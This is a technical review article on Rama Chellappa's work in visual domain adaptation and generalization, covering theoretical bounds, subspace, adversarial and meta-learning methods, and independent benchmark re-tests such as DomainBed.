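# Rama Chellappa's work on domain adaptation and robustness to distribution shift

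## Domain shift and the 2015 surveys

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that tries to make models work on data unlike their training data. Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher, spent 29 years at the University of Maryland and is now a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor at Johns Hopkins University. Since 2011, he and his co-authors, many of them his students, have built adaptation methods for image recognition. In 2015, he and three colleagues published two surveys of the young field.

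An image classifier trained on labelled pictures tends to lose accuracy on pictures of a different kind. A domain is a body of data collected under similar conditions, such as product photographs or webcam images. A model trains on labelled data from the source domain and must work on data from the target domain, which has few labels or none. Domain shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the distributions of the two. In *Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, the longer of the two surveys, Gopalan, Li and colleagues (2015) trace this shift to changes in lighting, viewpoint, blur, resolution, occlusion and type of sensor. As an example, they note that pictures of the Eiffel Tower taken by expert photographers and by casual visitors can have very different properties, even though the scene is the same.

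The gap can be wide in practice. *Design of Unbiased, Adaptive and Robust AI Systems* (Chellappa, 2021), a set of talk slides, compares the curated videos of a traffic-analysis competition with feeds from working traffic cameras. Most of the competition images measure 1920 by 1080 pixels, while most of those from the working cameras measure 320 by 240, one twenty-seventh as many pixels. The working cameras' feeds also have lower frame rates, compression artifacts and torn frames. Another slide, which Chellappa credits to Hien Nguyen of the University of Houston, describes a pathology neural network that does well on tissue images from the laboratory that supplied its training data but poorly on images from another laboratory, where differences in slide thickness and reagents alter the colour, brightness and texture.

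Vision researchers took up the problem around 2010. In *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) presented one of the first studies of domain shift in object recognition. A model represents an image as a list of numbers called features. They used labelled examples to learn a transformation that reduces the effect of new imaging conditions on these features. They also collected a dataset for comparing methods. Its web page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, lists 4,652 images in 31 categories from three domains: the web, digital SLR cameras and webcams.

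### What shifts and what stays the same

In his 2021 slides, Chellappa distinguishes domain adaptation from transfer learning using P(X) and P(Y|X), where X is an image or its features and Y is its label. P(X) describes how often each sort of image occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the image. In domain adaptation, P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y|X) stays about the same. For example, a worse camera changes how a mug looks in an image but not its label. In transfer learning, P(X) stays about the same and P(Y|X) differs. The monograph makes the distinction less formally, describing transfer learning as carrying knowledge from some categories to others, for instance from tigers, lions, antelopes and cows to the saola, a mammal so rare that few pictures of it exist.

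Csurka's *Domain Adaptation for Visual Applications* (2017) and Wang and Deng's *Deep Visual Domain Adaptation* (2018) both treat domain adaptation as the kind of transfer learning in which the task stays the same. Csurka adds that a shared P(Y|X) is a rather strong assumption that does not always hold in real applications, so a wider definition requires only that the two domains share a set of labels.

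Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a target domain using some data from that domain during training. It is unsupervised when none of those data have labels. Domain generalization is harder because the model must work on a new target domain after training only on several source domains. *Domain Generalization in Vision*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, dates the introduction of this problem to 2011. Chellappa listed domain generalization first among the open problems in his 2021 slides, next to his group's 2018 method, MetaReg.

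### A worked example and a bound

A classifier can fail under domain shift even when every label keeps its meaning. Suppose a fruit dealer sorts bananas by a colour reading that runs from 1 (green) to 15 (brown). Bananas that read 6 to 12 are fit for sale and the others are not. The training photographs come from a warehouse where the fruit is young, and readings 1 to 10 occur equally often. The classifier, which can use only a single cut-off, learns to accept everything above 5.5 and makes no mistakes on warehouse fruit. In the shop the fruit is older, and readings 6 to 15 occur equally often. The classifier accepts all of it, including the brown bananas at 13, 14 and 15, so its error rate rises from zero to 30%. P(Y|X) is the same in both places, but the training photographs included no brown bananas.

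How bad can such a failure get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for classifiers that choose between two labels. For every classifier h in a chosen class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of source images that h gets wrong, and ordinary training works on this term alone.

The quantity d measures the distance between the domains relative to the classifiers in H. For each pair of classifiers in H, there is a gap between how often they disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images, and d is twice the largest such gap. Estimating d requires no labels because it depends only on disagreements. Ben-David and colleagues prefer it to a standard general-purpose distance, which can't be estimated accurately from finite samples and also counts differences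 that couldn't cause errors for any classifier in H. They approximate distances of this type by training a classifier to tell source data from target data. The worse it performs, the closer the domains are.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the member of H for which that sum is smallest. When λ is large, no classifier in H works well on both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to work well on the target. Measuring λ requires target labels, which an unsupervised method lacks. When d is estimated from finite samples, the bound gains a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

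The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on a target image only if the best joint classifier is wrong or h disagrees with it. The two classifiers disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, where their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these limits gives the bound.

In the banana example, ½d is 0.5 because the rules "accept above 5.5" and "accept everything" disagree on half of the warehouse fruit and none of the shop fruit, and no other pair of rules has a larger gap. The classifier already uses the best joint rule, so λ is 0.3. The bound on the error is therefore 80%, which is correct but loose, since the true error is 30%.

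Making source and target look alike shrinks d, but it doesn't always reduce the error. Subtracting 5 from every shop reading makes the two sets of readings match perfectly, so d is zero, but the error climbs to 80% because the cut-off now rejects good fruit at 6 to 10 and still accepts the brown. Suppose instead that the shop's fruit is as young as the warehouse's, and warm lamps add 5 to each reading. The unlabelled shop readings are still 6 to 15, but now subtracting 5 removes every error.

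| Case | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older fruit, raw readings | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Older fruit, minus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Warm lamps, raw readings | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Warm lamps, minus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No amount of unlabelled data would let the dealer tell the two cases apart without some knowledge of why the readings shifted. The lamp example also supports Csurka's caution about P(Y|X), because a raw reading of 8 means good fruit in the warehouse and green fruit in the shop. The same labelling rule holds in both places only after the correction.

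### The two surveys

Gopalan and colleagues published their monograph of about a hundred pages on 11 March 2015. In May, the same four authors, Vishal Patel, Raghuraman Gopalan, Ruonan Li and Chellappa, published a 17-page article, *Visual Domain Adaptation*, in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*. *Visual Domain Adaptation* starts from the observation that any change in distribution after a classifier is trained can degrade its performance. It presents domain adaptation as an attempt to limit this loss and surveys recent advances.

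The monograph is organised by the data available to the developer. In the unsupervised setting, the target domain has no labels, as with a live video feed that nobody could have labelled beforehand. Most of the methods it covers for this setting either describe each domain by a subspace, spanned by a few directions that capture most of the variation in its features, or look for low-rank representations, which also describe the data with few dimensions.

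In the semi-supervised setting some target images have labels, perhaps because someone has labelled a few images in a new collection or because text accompanies them. Gopalan and colleagues see the benefit in correspondence, since a few labelled pairs show how a category's appearance has changed from one domain to the other. Those labels would also distinguish a change caused by old bananas from one caused by warm lamps. Ben-David and colleagues had already analysed how much weight the target labels should get. Their learner minimises α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error, and the best α depends on the distance between the domains and on the sizes of the two samples. In their tests on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α beat using only source data, using only target data, and weighting every example equally.

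The third setting has several source domains, several target domains, or both. Images from a web search may mix SLR photographs, webcam frames, drawings and paintings, and Gopalan and colleagues advise separating them into more uniform source domains before adapting. The same chapter covers heterogeneous adaptation, in which even the features differ in type or number, as they do between ordinary images and depth images from a Kinect sensor.

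Most methods of this generation take the features as given and correct for the shift afterwards. Csurka sorts them by what they alter:

- Instance re-weighting gives each source example a weight according to how likely it would be in the target domain. With the older bananas, readings 1 to 5 would get weight zero and readings 6 to 10 would keep theirs. This would not help with brown fruit, since no labelled example lies there.
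- Parameter adaptation moves the decision boundary of the trained classifier and generally needs some target labels.
- Feature augmentation lengthens the feature list. In Hal Daumé's version a source image x becomes (x, x, 0) and a target image becomes (x, 0, x), so that a classifier can learn which features the domains share and which belong to one of them. Csurka also places here the intermediate-subspace method that Gopalan, Li and Chellappa introduced in 2011.
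- Feature alignment and feature transformation change the numbers themselves. One alignment method rescales the source features until their variances and correlations match the target's, while transformation methods project both domains into a common space in which their distributions lie closer together.

The monograph's formal set-up assumes that source and target contain the same categories. The monograph describes the open-set problem, where this assumption fails, as one of the field's unsolved questions. If a fifth of the target images show objects from categories absent in training, a classifier that must pick a known category will mislabel at least a fifth of the target images, however well the features line up.

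Gopalan and colleagues also warn against relying on larger datasets alone to solve the problem. They credit the growth of data with much of computer vision's progress since the early 2000s, but cite studies in which more training data did not guarantee good performance, and note that badly used data can do harm. The bound supports their warning, because more source examples bring the measured source error closer to the true one but do not change d or λ. More photographs of warehouse bananas, for example, would still not include brown ones. Gopalan and colleagues suggest combining statistical methods with existing knowledge of the physics and geometry of images, such as how illumination changes a picture, because such models may achieve more with less data. They concede that the assumptions behind a physical model may be too restrictive for images taken in uncontrolled conditions.

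### Dictionary-based adaptation

After subspaces, the group's second early line of work used dictionaries. A dictionary is a collection of basic patterns, called atoms, and sparse coding rebuilds each image as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Atoms learned from sharp product photographs rebuild blurred webcam frames badly, and the error left over is called the residue. Ni, Qiu and Chellappa (2013) used this residue to adapt a dictionary to a new domain, in a method that Csurka describes step by step. Starting with a dictionary for the source domain, they rebuild the target images and adjust the dictionary slightly to reduce the residue. Repeating this produces a chain of intermediate dictionaries that changes smoothly from source to target. The method then joins an image's representations under these dictionaries into one long feature list and trains a classifier on it. Building the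 chain takes no class labels, so the method suits both the unsupervised and the semi-supervised setting. A later design in Chellappa's slides learns a separate transformation for each domain, together with one dictionary that both share, and stacks several such layers. This makes it more like a deep network, though it is still built from dictionaries.

### What later surveys added

The largest omission is deep learning. Wang and Deng count the magazine article among five earlier surveys that cover only shallow methods, which adapt features without training a deep network for the purpose. Timing explains much of this. The authors did know of the newer work, since the monograph cites a 2013 workshop paper on deep learning for domain adaptation that Gopalan co-wrote.

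Wang and Deng cite evidence that domain shift still hurts the performance of deep networks, and that features transfer less well the higher they sit in the network. Deep adaptation methods reduce the shift while training the features, and Wang and Deng divide them into three groups. Discrepancy-based methods fine-tune the network on target data, often while penalising a measured difference between the domains. Adversarial methods train a second network to predict which domain an image came from, and train the features to make that prediction fail. This resembles how Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance between domains. Reconstruction-based methods train the network to rebuild its input images as an extra task, so that the features keep the information that matters in both domains.

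More recent work also drops the assumption, shared by all three of the monograph's settings, that the source data remain available. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) includes source-free adaptation among the newer directions. In this setting, the developer has a trained model and unlabelled target images but no access to the original training set, which is likely when that set consists of another hospital's scans.

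## Adapting a model with unlabelled images from the new domain

Chellappa's group has used unlabelled target images in increasingly ambitious ways, from reshaping fixed features in 2011 to adapting whole video networks in 2023. The baseline throughout is source-only accuracy, which is the accuracy on the target domain of a model trained on source data without adaptation.

### A path of subspaces

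In *Domain Adaptation for Object Recognition: An Unsupervised Approach*, Gopalan, Li and Chellappa presented an intermediate-subspace method inspired by incremental learning, in which a learner reaches a distant goal through intermediate steps. The method starts with features from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. It then computes a new list of features for each image, which can be used to train an ordinary classifier.

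The method first finds a subspace for each domain by principal component analysis. All subspaces of the same dimension, such as all planes through the origin, form a curved space called the Grassmann manifold. The source and target subspaces are two points on this manifold, and the method picks a few intermediate subspaces along the shortest path between them. It then projects every image onto the source, target and intermediate subspaces, joins the projections into one long list and compresses the list. A classifier trained on the compressed lists from source images can then label the target images.

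A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the source features vary along a line at 0° and the target features along a line at 60°, with intermediate lines at 20° and 40°. Projecting a source image at (1, 0) onto the four lines gives the features 1, 0.94, 0.77 and 0.5, which are the cosines of the four angles. A target image one unit along its own line, at (0.5, 0.87), has the same features in reverse order. The cosine similarity of the two images, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, rises from 0.5 with the original coordinates to 0.90 with the new features.

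It rises because the new features shrink differences along 120°, the direction in which the two images differ. A step of length 1 in that direction has length 0.75 in the new features, while an equal step along the middle of the path, at 30°, has length 1.85. This helps if only the camera causes variation along 120°. If the same direction also separates mugs from bowls, the classifier loses information it needs.

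The method leaves several settings open, including the number of subspaces and their dimension. Gong, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Geodesic Flow Kernel for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, objected that a developer with few or no target labels has no practical way to tune them. They replaced the sample of subspaces with all the subspaces on the path. Their kernel, a function that returns the similarity of two images x and x′ directly, is

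k(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ (Φ(t)ᵀx)ᵀ(Φ(t)ᵀx′) dt = xᵀGx′

where Φ(t) is the subspace a fraction t of the way from source to target. The infinitely long feature lists never have to be written out, because a closed formula gives the matrix G from the two end subspaces and the angles between them. In the two-line example the similarity comes to 0.94. The one remaining setting is the dimension of the subspaces, and a rule based on unlabelled data selects it. Chellappa's group made a similar move the same year, when Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *A Grassmann Manifold-based Domain Adaptation Approach*, integrated the distance between projections along the whole path.

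Gong and colleagues compared the kernel with their own re-implementation of the 2011 method, using its published settings. They tested ten object classes in four domains: the Amazon, webcam and DSLR images from Saenko and colleagues, and Caltech-256. Over the eight pairings in their main results, accuracy averages 25.8% with the original features, 35.4% with the 2011 method's sampled subspaces and 38.5% with the kernel. A version of the kernel that also uses the source labels to choose the source subspace averages 41.9%, so the integral accounts for about half of that version's 6.5-point lead over the 2011 method. The integral's benefit varies by pairing, from almost nothing for Caltech to Amazon (36.8 to 36.9%) to 8.9 points for DSLR to webcam.

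Both methods assume that the shortest path describes the shift well. Caseiro, Henriques and colleagues (2015) argue in *Beyond the shortest path* that this path is too inflexible for real data. They also point out that the 2011 method averages several source domains into one. Their method instead fits a smooth curve through or near each source.

### Training through an image generator

The subspace methods correct existing features, whereas *Generate to Adapt* (Sankaranarayanan, Balaji, Castillo and Chellappa, 2018) trains the features themselves, using four networks. The encoder turns an image into features, and the classifier predicts a class from them. The generator turns features, random noise and a label code into an image. The discriminator takes a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is a real source image, as well as a probability for each class. Since target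 images have no labels, their label code is always an extra "fake" class.

Each round of training updates the networks in turn. The discriminator learns to accept real source images, to classify them and to reject generated ones. The generator learns, from source features only, to produce images that the discriminator accepts and assigns to the right class. The classifier learns to label source images. The encoder's loss has three parts:

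L = L_class + α·L_gen + β·L_target

L_class is the classifier's error on source images, measured as −log of the probability it gives to the true class. L_gen is the same quantity for the discriminator's classification of an image generated from source features. L_target is log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "real source image" that the discriminator gives to an image generated from target features. The encoder can lower L_target only by changing the target features so that the generator turns them into more convincing source images. Because the generator was trained on source features, this pulls the target features towards the source ones. After training, the generator and discriminator are no longer needed.

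Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on house numbers and handwritten digits, on the Office dataset (the same Amazon, webcam and DSLR images), and on adaptation from computer-generated images to real ones.

| Source → target | Source-only (%) | Best earlier method (%) | Generate to Adapt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) → handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60.3 | 82.0 | 92.4 |
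| Office, average of six pairings | 76.1 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| Rendered 3D models (CAD) → photographs (PASCAL) | 38.1 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

The gains over the source-only baseline are large, but outside the digits the lead over the best earlier method is only about two points. The digit score comes from the same 60,000 MNIST images that the method trained on without labels, as in earlier work, so it measures how well the method labels a fixed collection rather than new images. The starting network also matters, and with ResNet-50 instead of VGG16, the CAD-to-PASCAL result is 46.5%, up from a baseline of 30.2%.

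On the Office dataset, Generate to Adapt improved accuracy even though the generated images were poor and repetitive. Such images would harm methods that use them as extra training data, but Generate to Adapt uses the generator only for the training signal it passes back to the encoder.

### UNITE and large pre-trained models

By 2023 an adaptation method could start from much stronger models. Reddy, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation with Masked Pre-Training and Collaborative Self-Training*, present UNITE, a method for recognising actions in video. Chellappa is the last of its six authors. UNITE relies on CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and accompanying text from the internet. CLIP can classify a video frame without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "A video of a person run", one per class. It handles each frame separately,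 however, so it cannot use motion. UNITE trains a video network that can, in three stages:

1. Masked pre-training uses only unlabelled target videos. CLIP processes the full frames, while the video network receives a fifth of the patches and must reproduce CLIP's features for them.
2. Fine-tuning trains the video network on labelled source videos, with smaller updates to its early layers to preserve what it learned about the target.
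3. Self-training lets CLIP and the video network guess a label for each target video. If they agree, UNITE keeps the label. If they disagree, it takes the guess of the more confident model, provided that this model's confidence is above a threshold and the other's is not. Otherwise it skips the video. The video network then learns to predict these labels with four-fifths of each video hidden, while it continues to train on labelled source videos.

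The threshold is 0.1. With only eight classes, each model's highest probability is at least 0.125, because the probabilities add up to one. Both models therefore always exceed the threshold, and UNITE keeps only the videos on which they agree.

One of the test benchmarks, Daily-DA, has eight classes of everyday actions, such as drinking and waving. Its roughly 19,000 videos come from four collections, including ARID, which was filmed in poor light. The other two benchmarks contain mostly sports.

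| Benchmark | Source-only (%) | CLIP alone (%) | UNITE (%) | Trained on target labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-DA | 49.6 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Sports-DA | 86.7 | 89.9 | 94.0 | 98.9 |
| UCF–HMDB | 84.4 | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.2 |

CLIP alone beats the source-only baseline on all three, so some of UNITE's gain comes from CLIP's existing training. The remaining gain is 5.9 points on Daily-DA. Combining the two adaptation stages also improves accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. From ARID to the HMDB collection, pre-training alone raises accuracy from 49.6 to 51.7%, self-training alone raises it to 60.8%, and both together raise it to 67.9%. Much of this improvement comes from hiding most of each video during self-training, since training on whole target videos gives only 54.6%.

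UNITE improves on the source-only baseline in eleven of Daily-DA's twelve pairings. In the twelfth, from Moments-in-Time to ARID, accuracy falls from 52.1% to 44.1%. Pretraining on labelled video can also help more than adaptation. When the video network starts from weights trained on the labelled Kinetics-400 collection, the source-only average on Daily-DA is 63.2%, above UNITE's 59.2%. Reddy and colleagues reasonably avoid this starting point because Kinetics is itself one of Daily-DA's domains and includes six of the benchmark's eight actions, so the comparison would no longer be unsupervised. But the labelled start also does better from HMDB to ARID, where Kinetics is neither source nor target, reaching 57.2% without adaptation against 48.0% for UNITE.

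### Matching the wrong classes

Matching two sets of features can pair the wrong classes. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues saw this when they removed parts of Generate to Adapt and tested how well it adapted from Amazon to webcam images. A model trained only on the Amazon images was 68.4% accurate. Adding a discriminator that only distinguished real images from generated ones raised accuracy to 80.5%, but there were "mismatched mappings", in which features produced images of the wrong class. For example, a convincing picture of a keyboard can pass this discriminator even if the features came from a laptop. Restoring the discriminator's class output raised accuracy to 89.5%.

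The class output reduces the problem but cannot rule it out, because it learns from source labels alone. A perfect match between the feature distributions can even make errors unavoidable. Suppose that half of the source images show mugs and half show bowls, while 80% of the target images show mugs. If the two feature distributions are identical, any classifier will label the same share of both domains as mugs. A classifier that gets every source image right will therefore label half of the target images as mugs, and at least 30% of its target labels will be wrong. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, alignment has reduced d to zero but increased λ.

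Self-training does not force the distributions to match, but it can reinforce the model's mistakes. In UNITE's test from ARID to HMDB, accuracy on "pick" and "run" fell during self-training, which tends to favour classes the model already recognises well. The labelled source videos limit such errors. Removing them from the last stage lowers accuracy from 67.9% to 42.1%, below the source-only baseline.

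### Independent tests

Developers of a new method usually copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-implemented algorithms from 20 papers and tuned them all the same way on 19 tasks, using target labels to choose each algorithm's settings. On OfficeHome, which has twelve tasks with everyday objects, the source-only baseline averages 62.6%, an early adversarial method called DANN 65.7% and the best algorithm 69.8%. Seven algorithms score below the baseline. In papers from 2021, the best methods beat the source-only baseline by an average of 32.5 points on the OfficeHome task with the widest gap. The widest gap in the re-test is 12.7 points.

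Musgrave and colleagues list Generate to Adapt in their overview but did not retest it, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain if all methods were tuned equally. Their source-only baseline on Office averages 81.3%, compared with 76.1% in the Generate to Adapt paper, although both use ResNet-50. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Musgrave and colleagues scored held-out images and weighted each class equally.

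A more basic problem is choosing settings without target labels. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of those 35, the code used target labels to choose settings, which a real user of unsupervised adaptation could not do. The alternative is a validator, a score that estimates target accuracy without labels. One validator gives high scores to models whose predictions are confident on each image but varied across images. On the Amazon-to-webcam task, it selected a model with 77.8% accuracy, about the same as the source-only baseline, when the best available model had 94.7%. Two other validators selected models with 3.2% accuracy on the Office tasks, which is chance level for 31 classes.

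The group's own methods have the same difficulty. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose the loss weights for the digit tests using "validation splits", but they don't specify whether these included target labels. Reddy and colleagues justify UNITE's threshold by target accuracy on two pairings, and they leave a more principled rule to future work. Other thresholds scored between 12.5 points lower and 3.9 points higher on those pairings.

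*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) examines both how well adaptation algorithms can perform and how well validators choose among the trained versions of a model without target labels. On twelve shifts between photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, a model trained only on the source domain averages 50.3% accuracy. With target labels to guide the choice of version, DANN averages 57.2% and a newer algorithm, BNM, 59.5%. Without those labels, even the best validators often pick versions that do worse than the source-only model.

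Success at adapting from photographs to sketches may also be a poor guide to success on the shifts that matter in practice. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight datasets with shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals, new countries and new wildlife cameras. They chose settings using labelled data from a third distribution, neither source nor target, which is closer to what a developer could do. Most methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled source data. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, since all but one of the same implementations beat ordinary training on a standard photo-to-sketch test.

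The clear successes were on two image datasets. One consists of tissue slides from different hospitals, the kind of shift in Chellappa's pathology example. Ordinary training reaches 70.8% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, to imitate differences in staining raises this to 82.0% without any target data. DANN, which aligns features using unlabelled target slides, then lowers it to 68.4%. SwAV, which pre-trains on the unlabelled slides before training on the labelled ones, raises it to 91.4%, and Noisy Student, which trains on guessed labels but rarely updates them, reaches 86.7%. SwAV and Noisy Student belong to the same families of methods as UNITE's first and last stages. Self-training does not reliably help, however, since FixMatch, which updates its guessed labels constantly, reaches only 71.0%.

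Adaptation may still be worth pursuing. Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge that their shared training set-up may have disadvantaged some algorithms. They also found that some combinations of algorithm and validator work well if the developer fixes the algorithm in advance. The best of these loses only 1.2 points on average compared with using target labels to choose, though its algorithm, BSP, barely improves on the source-only baseline. Sagawa and colleagues see room for better use of unlabelled data, because models trained with the missing labels do far better. On their satellite images, the best adaptation method raises accuracy in the worst-performing region from 34.8 to 37.8%, while true labels for the same extra images raise it to 58.7%. Where labels are affordable, that difference supports Musgrave and colleagues' suggestion that the time and money lost to unreliable validators could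 be better spent on labelling target data.

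## Training for domains never seen

Developers can collect target images, with or without labels, only if they know the target domain in advance. Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018) argue in *MetaReg* that they rarely do, because deployed systems have to handle data from new sources. A self-driving car's perception system, for example, may fail in surroundings unlike those in its training data. Generate to Adapt, which the same three researchers co-wrote, needs images of the new surroundings before it can help. MetaReg, a domain generalization method, instead uses the differences between several source domains to prepare the model for an unseen one.

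### Learning a penalty

Developers often add a penalty on a network's weights to the training loss so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. Standard penalties such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight, reduce errors on new images from the same distribution. Balaji and colleagues point out that this benefit does not extend to a different distribution, and that a penalty that works across distributions is difficult to design by hand because domain shift is hard to describe mathematically. MetaReg therefore learns the penalty from the source domains.

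The method splits the classifier into a large feature network and a small task network, which turns the features into class probabilities. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train the feature network on all source domains together, then freeze it.
2. Give each source domain its own task network and train it on that domain alone.
3. Pick two source domains, a and b, at random. Copy the task network of a and train the copy for a few steps on images from a, with the current penalty added to the loss.
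4. Measure the copy's loss on images from b, this time without the penalty.
5. Adjust the penalty in the direction that would have made the loss on b smaller.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with many pairs. Then fix the penalty and use it to train one new task network on all source domains.

The penalty is

R(θ) = Σ φ_i|θ_i|

where θ_i is a weight of the task network and φ_i is the learned strength of the penalty on that weight. For θ = (2, 0.5) and φ = (0.3, −0.2), it comes to 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Training can lower this number by shrinking the first weight and enlarging the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the penalty alone changes the weights to (1.97, 0.52). Nothing in the penalty stops the second weight from growing further, so the classification loss has to do that.

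If step 3 is a single training step, step 5 raises φ_i when a slightly smaller weight would have reduced the loss on b, and lowers it when a slightly larger weight would have. If step 3 has several training steps, φ affects each of them, and the update has to trace its effect back through them all. This takes a lot of computation in a deep network, so Balaji and colleagues meta-train only the task network. They contrast their approach with MLDG, an earlier method that also trains on some source domains and tests on others, but that they consider hard to scale to deep networks such as ResNet.

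### Results on PACS

PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes, according to *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026). Its four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Balaji and colleagues held out one domain at a time, trained on the other three and averaged five runs. Plain training, the source-only baseline, is ordinary training on the pooled source images.

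| Held-out style | AlexNet, plain (%) | AlexNet, MetaReg (%) | ResNet-50, plain (%) | ResNet-50, MetaReg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 67.21 | 69.82 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Cartoon | 66.12 | 70.35 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| Photo | 88.47 | 91.07 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Sketch | 55.32 | 59.26 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 69.28 | 72.62 | 82.6 | 83.6 |

MetaReg gains 3.3 points over its baseline with AlexNet, an older network, and does worst on sketches. The earlier MLDG averaged 70.01%, but it started from a lower baseline of 67.24%, so MetaReg's gain is only about half a point larger.

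MetaReg's gain shrinks to 1.8 points with ResNet-18 and 1.0 with ResNet-50. Switching from AlexNet to ResNet-50 without MetaReg adds 13 points. The gain may be smaller partly because the task network is the last three layers of AlexNet but only the last layer of a ResNet. When AlexNet is tested on held-out cartoons, penalising only the last layer adds 1.2 points, while penalising all three adds 4.2.

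Balaji and colleagues also tried MetaReg on Amazon reviews, where a model trained on reviews of three types of product must classify reviews of a fourth as positive or negative. Average accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.2%. They note that even adaptation methods with access to unlabelled target reviews gain about as little on this dataset.

The learned strengths improve accuracy. With ResNet-18 and paintings held out, MetaReg scores 83.7%, while an ordinary penalty with every φ_i set to 1 scores 79.7%, no better than plain training at 79.9%. A penalty learned from a tenth of the data still gives 82.9%, so a developer who later receives more source images doesn't need to learn the penalty again. These results are a best case for ResNet-18, because MetaReg helps it more on paintings than on any other style.

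Four referees reviewed *MetaReg* (2018) for NIPS. Their reviews were favourable on the whole but raised several doubts. One referee called the benefit over the baselines relatively small. Another wanted a comparison with more competing methods and thought the scheme was close to earlier work, including MLDG. Two noticed a mismatch in the training. The penalty is learned from task networks trained on one domain each, but the final network is trained on all the domains at once. A third referee asked how similar the domains must be for the method to work, and called this the major open question. The published paper includes some tests that the referees requested, such as a test of the ordinary penalty, but it does not establish how similar the domains must be.

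### DomainBed

A gain of one point could easily come from better tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under equal conditions. It has seven image datasets, including PACS, and fourteen algorithms, one of which is plain training. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all. All the models started from the same ResNet-50, pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection, except those for two datasets of digits.

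They also compared choosing the settings by accuracy on held-out images from the source domains, on a source domain left out of training, and on the target itself. The last option is not available to a real user. They consider a method incomplete if it does not specify how to choose its settings.

When settings are chosen on images held back from the source domains, plain training averages 66.6% over the seven datasets. MLDG averages 66.7%, and the best method, CORAL, which matches the means and correlations of features across domains, averages 67.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats plain training by more than one point, but in their results CORAL leads by 1.8 points when settings are chosen on a left-out source domain. They found no improvement statistically significant.

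Published gains shrank in DomainBed's tests. RSC, a method from 2020, had a published score of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, just below plain training at 85.5%.

DomainBed did not test MetaReg. The appendix to the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper (2020) only describes the method and lists its published PACS score, 83.6%. DomainBed's plain training beats that score by about two points and beats the plain training in the MetaReg paper by three. Most of its lead over MetaReg comes from sketches, where it scores 79.3% and MetaReg scores 70.3%. MetaReg is ahead on paintings and photos. DomainBed varies the training images with random crops and colour changes. Without these, its plain training falls to 83.2% on PACS, roughly level with MetaReg.

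Of the methods DomainBed tested, MLDG is the most similar to MetaReg. MLDG averages 84.9% on PACS, and on sketches it scores 2.7 points lower than plain training, according to the scores by style in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). This makes it doubtful that MetaReg's one-point gain with ResNet-50 would hold up in a fair re-test, but the evidence isn't conclusive because MLDG, unlike MetaReg, doesn't learn a penalty.

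Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that a claim that an algorithm doesn't beat plain training holds only for the settings tested, and they leave readers to judge whether those settings are relevant. They also question whether the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains.

### Replies and explanations

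*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that information about the target can still leak into DomainBed's results. Researchers may choose the range of settings to search after seeing how those settings perform on the target. The protocol also allows different settings for each held-out domain, although a deployed model has to handle many unknown domains with the same settings. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but it is less clear that the leakage favours plain training over its competitors.

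Plain training is hard to beat because, as Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, one classifier can be right in every domain of the standard image datasets. A giraffe, for example, has the same label in a photo and a sketch. Pooling the source images is then enough in principle, but it is provably not enough when P(Y|X) changes between domains, so that the same input calls for different labels.

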